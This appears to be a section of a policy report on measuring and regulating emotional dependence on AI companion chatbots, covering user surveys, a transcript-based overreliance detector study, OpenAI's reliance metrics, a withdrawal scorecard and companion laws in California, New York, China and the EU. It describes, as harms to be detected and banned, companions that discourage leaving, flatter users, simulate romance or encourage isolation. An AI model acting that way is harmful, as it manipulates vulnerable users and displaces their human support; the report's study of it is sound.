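Checklists help with features that are either present or absent. Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, built one from 43 studies and tried it on the chatbot Woebot. They had trouble judging subjective qualities such as empathy and transparency. Woebot did well on transparency, for example, but crucial information was often buried deep in its resources. A maker can use a checklist to confirm that an app has a crisis page, but has to watch people use the app to learn whether they can find that page.

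### Measuring what happens to users

After release, the maker should regularly ask users directly about dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a questionnaire, LLM-D12, that separates dependence on a language model for tasks from emotional dependence on it. Someone who needs a companion to remember her tablets would score high on task dependence, which may not be a problem. The maker should be more concerned about a rise in emotional dependence, especially among users who also report lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down.

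To measure displacement, the maker can use the monthly questions already suggested, about contact, confiding and requests for help.

A referral should count as complete only when the user has spoken to a person. Otherwise, a company whose companion displayed 1,000 crisis referrals could truthfully report 1,000 referrals, even if only 300 users tapped the link and 40 spoke to a person.

To measure how easy it is to leave, testers can try to end a chat, use the companion less and delete the account. They should record how long each takes and whether the companion's messages discourage them.

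All of these measures need a comparison group. The maker could randomly assign willing new users to start now or in three months, or to a version with or without the feature being tested. Both groups should have the same crisis help throughout.

The groups also have to be large. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. To detect an effect of that size, a company would need 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group, to finish the study. A company with 500 users can't do this alone, and a finding of "no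 significant harm" from so few would mean little.

### A detector for overreliance

Surveys are slow, and people may not notice their own dependence. In a study published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether software could find signs of dependence in conversations. They argue that conversation length is too coarse a measure, and that how people rely on a companion should be kept separate from whether they come to harm.

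The researchers used transcripts that Replika and Character.AI users had donated. After removing pure role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 adults. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm, such as distress or loss of autonomy arising from the relationship with the AI. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported. Agreement on the overreliance behaviours was fairly good, with a median of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

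At least one of the 14 overreliance behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of those messages. The researchers found relational harm in 12 conversations, so at least 60 of the 72 showed overreliance without visible relational harm.

The researchers then gave three openly available language models the task of finding each behaviour. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

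F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best result for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Conversations containing it | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge emotional matters | 13 | 0.93 |
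| Catching emotions from it | 9 | 0.91 |
| Distress when it fails to play its role | 8 | 0.77 |
| Distress after conflict with it | 6 | 0.78 |
| Claiming that only the AI meets one's needs | 5 | 0.96 |
| Having no need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Feeling less alone | 4 | 1.00 |
| Making the AI part of one's identity | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress about the bond itself | 2 | 0.96 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0 |

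Twelve of the 14 detectors met the researchers' standard. The other two, for compulsive use and displacement, found no real cases, although these are the behaviours a maker of a protective companion most needs to know about. Both were rare in the transcripts and are hard to see there. For example, a man who has stopped ringing his sister may never mention it. Usage records and surveys are more likely to reveal such behaviour.

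The high scores also overstate how well the detectors work. Each score comes from the best of many combinations of model and prompt, chosen using the same conversations that produced the score. The researchers also tested the models on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, although real cases are much rarer. For example, users depended on the AI for comfort in only 178 of 12,726 messages, or 1.4%. Suppose a detector has 80% precision and 80% recall on a test set with 100 real cases and 400 other messages. It finds 80 of the real cases and wrongly flags 20 other messages, a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 messages at the natural rate, it would find 112 of the 140 real cases and wrongly flag 493 other messages, so only 19% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be better, because the researchers deliberately drew half of the comparison messages from other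 overreliance behaviours, which are easy to confuse with the one being tested. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the detectors at natural rates.

The transcripts provide little evidence about slow changes, because the median history covered only about a tenth of a day among the 63 people whose records included usable times. Some of the behaviours are also ordinary, such as writing that they feel less alone, which at least some users should do if a companion meant to relieve loneliness is working. Nguyen and colleagues accept that none of the 14 behaviours is harmful in itself and recommend acting on recurring combinations. For instance, if Martin keeps asking the companion to judge his relationships, it could ask for his own view first. The researchers would require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and would never let a detector alone trigger a drastic one.

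Detecting emotional dependence also means monitoring intimate conversations. A company could use a dependence score to find the customers least likely to cancel. It should keep these scores from its marketing and product-growth teams, delete them quickly and tell users that the scores exist.

### What OpenAI has published about reliance

OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance than most companies. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. It also described how it wanted ChatGPT to respond to these users and used an automated grader to check replies in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations against that description. The grader rated an updated GPT-5 model 97% compliant, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.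 OpenAI estimated that the update had cut undesirable replies about reliance by roughly 80% in real use, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

These figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not how users' behaviour changes. A model could encourage every user to see friends and still take up the evenings they used to spend with those friends. The 97% figure also depends on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, and the clinicians it consulted often disagreed about what was acceptable.

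Outsiders can check some of this by recruiting users for trials or by sending scripted conversations to the models, as Nepal and colleagues did, although the consumer app may have safety layers that the API lacks. They can't recalculate the 0.15% or the 80% without access to the conversations, the grader and its instructions. OpenAI could let an independent team rerun the grader on a random sample inside its own systems, publish the error rates and report the results for heavy users separately, because an average across all users could hide a serious problem among the few who talk to ChatGPT every night.

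### A sample scorecard

A company should decide before launch under what conditions it would withdraw a companion, and it can set these out in a scorecard like this one. The thresholds are illustrative, and no study has established them. A service for people in crisis would need different thresholds from a companion for ordinary loneliness.

| Measure | Continue | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
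| Replies that help or encourage self-harm, in 1,000 simulated crises | None | A reply that misses clear danger | One or more |
| Emotional dependence compared with the control group | Less than 0.1 SD higher | 0.1 to 0.2 SD higher | More than 0.2 SD higher |
| Days with in-person contact compared with the control group | Less than 5% lower | 5% to 10% lower | More than 10% lower |
| Users who have told a person about their main worry | No lower than in the control group | Up to 5 points lower | More than 5 points lower |
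| Accepted referrals that lead to a conversation with a person within two weeks | At least 40% | 20% to 39% | Less than 20% |
| Testers who can delete the companion within two minutes | At least 95% | 80% to 94% | Less than 80% |

SD stands for standard deviation. Pausing means the company stops accepting new users and turns off the feature it suspects, while crisis help and existing alerts keep running. If the crisis replies are dangerous, the company must replace them at once with a safer version or human staff.

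Suppose that after three months a companion has a 4.7-star rating and people use it for 70 minutes a day. Users' dependence is 0.08 standard deviations higher than the control group's, which is acceptable. But they see other people in person on 3.5 days a week, 12.5% fewer than the control group's 4.0, so the company pauses. If it then finds that the gap is concentrated among people who receive an evening notification, it could remove the notification and test again.

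A companion that makes no dangerous replies in 1,000 simulated crises could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, by a rule of thumb for 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 real crises a year would lead to about 30 dangerous replies. The company therefore also needs a way for users and relatives to report failures. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth should have the authority to order a pause.

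### California's two laws

Legal duties only partly overlap with this scorecard. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A general assistant is not clearly exempt, because the exemption for productivity tools covers bots used "only" for such purposes. A talking robot for older people also seems to be covered if it builds a relationship with its owner.

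The law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. Operators have to tell adults they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued, but not how many of those referrals led to help.

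The law contains nothing on dependence or the replacement of human contact. An earlier version would have required regular independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive use, according to a California Legislature analysis.

A second law, signed in September 2026, covers both subjects for children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators, from July 2027, to assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, reduce those risks and submit to independent audits. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify this. By default, the companion must keep no memory of earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

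Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming feelings, simulating romance, discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The wording still allows a companion to comfort a child. It could say that a quarrel sounds painful and ask who else knows about it, but it couldn't tell the child to come to it whenever they feel sad.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm. The law's text is more flexible. If the threat is credible and imminent, an operator can either alert a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The first option is excluded if alerting the parent could put the child in serious danger. This exception would help Leah,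 the 15-year-old whose stepfather hits her. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

The new law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, but its own main duties don't begin until July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the three-hour reminder may not be compulsory for the six months before its replacement begins. A careful operator would keep the old protections in place until July 2027.

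Outsiders will learn little from the audits. An earlier version of the bill required the attorney general to publish an annual report on them, according to a record of the bill's amendments (CalMatters, 2026). Under the final version, the attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause, and the report stays confidential.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) explains that a system counts as a companion only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A maker might therefore avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, even though these could reveal that someone is in trouble.

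Companions that meet the definition must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Users of every age must also receive a notice that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, although once a day is enough for this opening notice, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

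The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors and covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation. The banned features include claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattery, and encouraging a minor to isolate themselves or keep the chats secret. Operators can offer these features to adults, but only after checking their age by an approved method, and having users tick a box is not enough.

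Some of the bans conflict with a companion's protective role. A chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about emotions, or use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. If a 15-year-old mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating lunch and on Thursday that she feels faint, the companion is not allowed to connect the two. California also requires memory to be off by default, but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's ban on personal opinions would prevent a companion from answering "I'd wait until morning" when a teenager asks what to do about a hostile text.

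### China, Europe and the US federal government

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2 applies them to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, Japanese translation). *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that this excludes customer service. The measures require safety assessments, steps against addiction, and extra protection for minors and older people.

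The government's December 2025 draft shows how detailed such rules can be. It would have barred providers from designing their services to replace social interaction. Providers would have had to watch for signs of dependence, prompt users to pause after two hours, and let them leave easily. If a user clearly stated an intention to die, a human would have had to take over the conversation and alert a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have banned simulating an older user's relatives. Providers have to follow the April 2026 text, whose wording may differ.

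董 and 汪 (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final measures classify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and they propose considering users' mental state as well. For example, a recently bereaved man of 45 is neither a minor nor an older person, but he may be more at risk than many people of 80. Considering his mental state would mean assessing it, though, which raises the privacy problem of detectors again.

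The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, but its AI Act (2024) applies to them. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whether through manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion that begged a disabled user not to leave might break this rule if the harm was serious enough, but ordinary displacement of human support would be much harder to prove.

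Congress has done little to regulate AI in the United States, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). General consumer-protection law still applies, and eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. However, a federal executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court, as Nelson Mullins reports. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so companies should keep complying until a court or Congress intervenes.

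| Rule | Who it covers | Crisis duties | Reminders | Dependence and human contact | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Companion chatbots, with extra duties for known minors | A published protocol and referral | AI notice if users could be misled, and three-hour reminders for known minors | No specific duty | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
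| California SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | Companion chatbots that children can use | Referral, plus parental notice or direct helpline access in imminent danger | Periodic AI notices, usage reminders and default time limits | No encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging children from telling adults about health or safety worries | Audits, and lawsuits by prosecutors or harmed children |
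| New York's first law, in force | Companions that meet a three-part definition, for users of any age | Detection and referral | At the start and every three hours | No specific duty | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| New York's minors law, from January 2027 | Almost any conversational AI | No content that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm | No timed reminder, but no deception about being a machine | No simulated relationships or encouragement to isolate | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation and destruction of data |
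| China's measures, in force | Public services offering continuing emotional interaction | Human takeover and emergency contact in the draft | A pause prompt after two hours in the draft | Steps against addiction, and no aim of replacing social interaction in the draft | Government regulators |
| EU AI Act, relevant rules in force | AI systems that interact with people | None specific to companions | AI notice unless obvious | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability likely to cause significant harm | Mainly national authorities, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

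### Do reminders and breaks work?

Reminders that a companion isn't human help people who don't know it, such as a young child, a person with dementia or a caller who hears a realistic voice. Most users of companion apps already know, and teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' research felt guilt or grief even though they knew.

*Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that such reminders could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't gossip or judge them, so a reminder could lead them to confide more. Telling an isolated person that their main source of comfort isn't human could also make them feel more alone.

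One case in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts fits the second concern. A woman who was afraid of losing her boyfriend was sad to find herself confiding in software because she felt there was nobody else. She knew it was software without needing a notice. But this is one user, and the sadness might also have pushed her to look for human company. No trial cited here has tested how legally required reminders affect dependence, loneliness or distress.

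The timing of the notices and reminders is also odd. If Martin lived in New York and chatted for 40 minutes every night, he would see about 180 notices in six months and probably stop reading them within a week. His chats would be too short to trigger the three-hour reminder. Someone who started at 11 p.m. and meant to be asleep by midnight wouldn't get that reminder until 2 a.m.

A maker can meet the requirement with a more useful message than the bare legal notice. Once a day, the companion could display, "You're talking to software, not a human. Nobody is watching this chat tonight. If you need someone to come, call Anna." This also corrects the belief that a person is on duty, which is more dangerous than mistaking the companion for a human. The maker could randomly assign users to this message or the bare notice, then compare their distress, whether they know who would respond in an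 emergency, and whom they contact the next day.

The evidence on breaks and time limits is just as thin. An hour-long limit could protect a teenager's sleep, but California's daily limit applies to each operator's chatbots separately, so she could switch to another company's app. The default limits also have no exception for a crisis, so an operator should keep its crisis support and a direct route to a helpline open after the time runs out.

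These US laws rely most on the duty of crisis referral, but nobody in Ajmani and colleagues' survey called a helpline. A company could follow the referral rules in both states without connecting any of its suicidal users with a person.

### Restricting companions or keeping them available

Legislators can justify restricting companions without proof that they harm most users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledges that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown, but cites research on addictive features and cases in which users hurt or killed themselves. Families bear the consequences if legislators wait for conclusive evidence, and the conversations and usage data that could provide it are held by companies. Children are also less able to judge a product that flatters them. Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts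 companion chatbot guardrails*, argued that the state's first law would keep digital companionship from taking priority over support from real people for vulnerable users.

Critics of broad laws worry that they remove help along with the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Business Council of New York State made a similar objection to New York's law on chatbots for minors in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Business groups have an interest in lighter rules, but so does a teenager who is afraid of her parents. If her usual app no longer helps her, she may move to one that ignores the law, or tell nobody.

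This is a strong objection to banning access to companions, memory of safety information or questions about how a user is, but a weak one to banning simulated romance with children, making users feel guilty for saying goodbye or claiming that only the companion understands the user. Removing these last three features would take little protection away from a lonely person, and Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that a less relationship-seeking companion can be just as helpful. Lawmakers can therefore restrict the features that create a bond without closing the service. New York could start by adding California's exception for safety information to its own ban on memory.

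For adult users, the US companion laws leave most decisions to the maker. A company could show Martin every required notice, refer him to a helpline whenever he mentioned suicide, and break none of these laws even as he stopped seeing his sister. The company would have to take its own measurements to detect that he was withdrawing from her.
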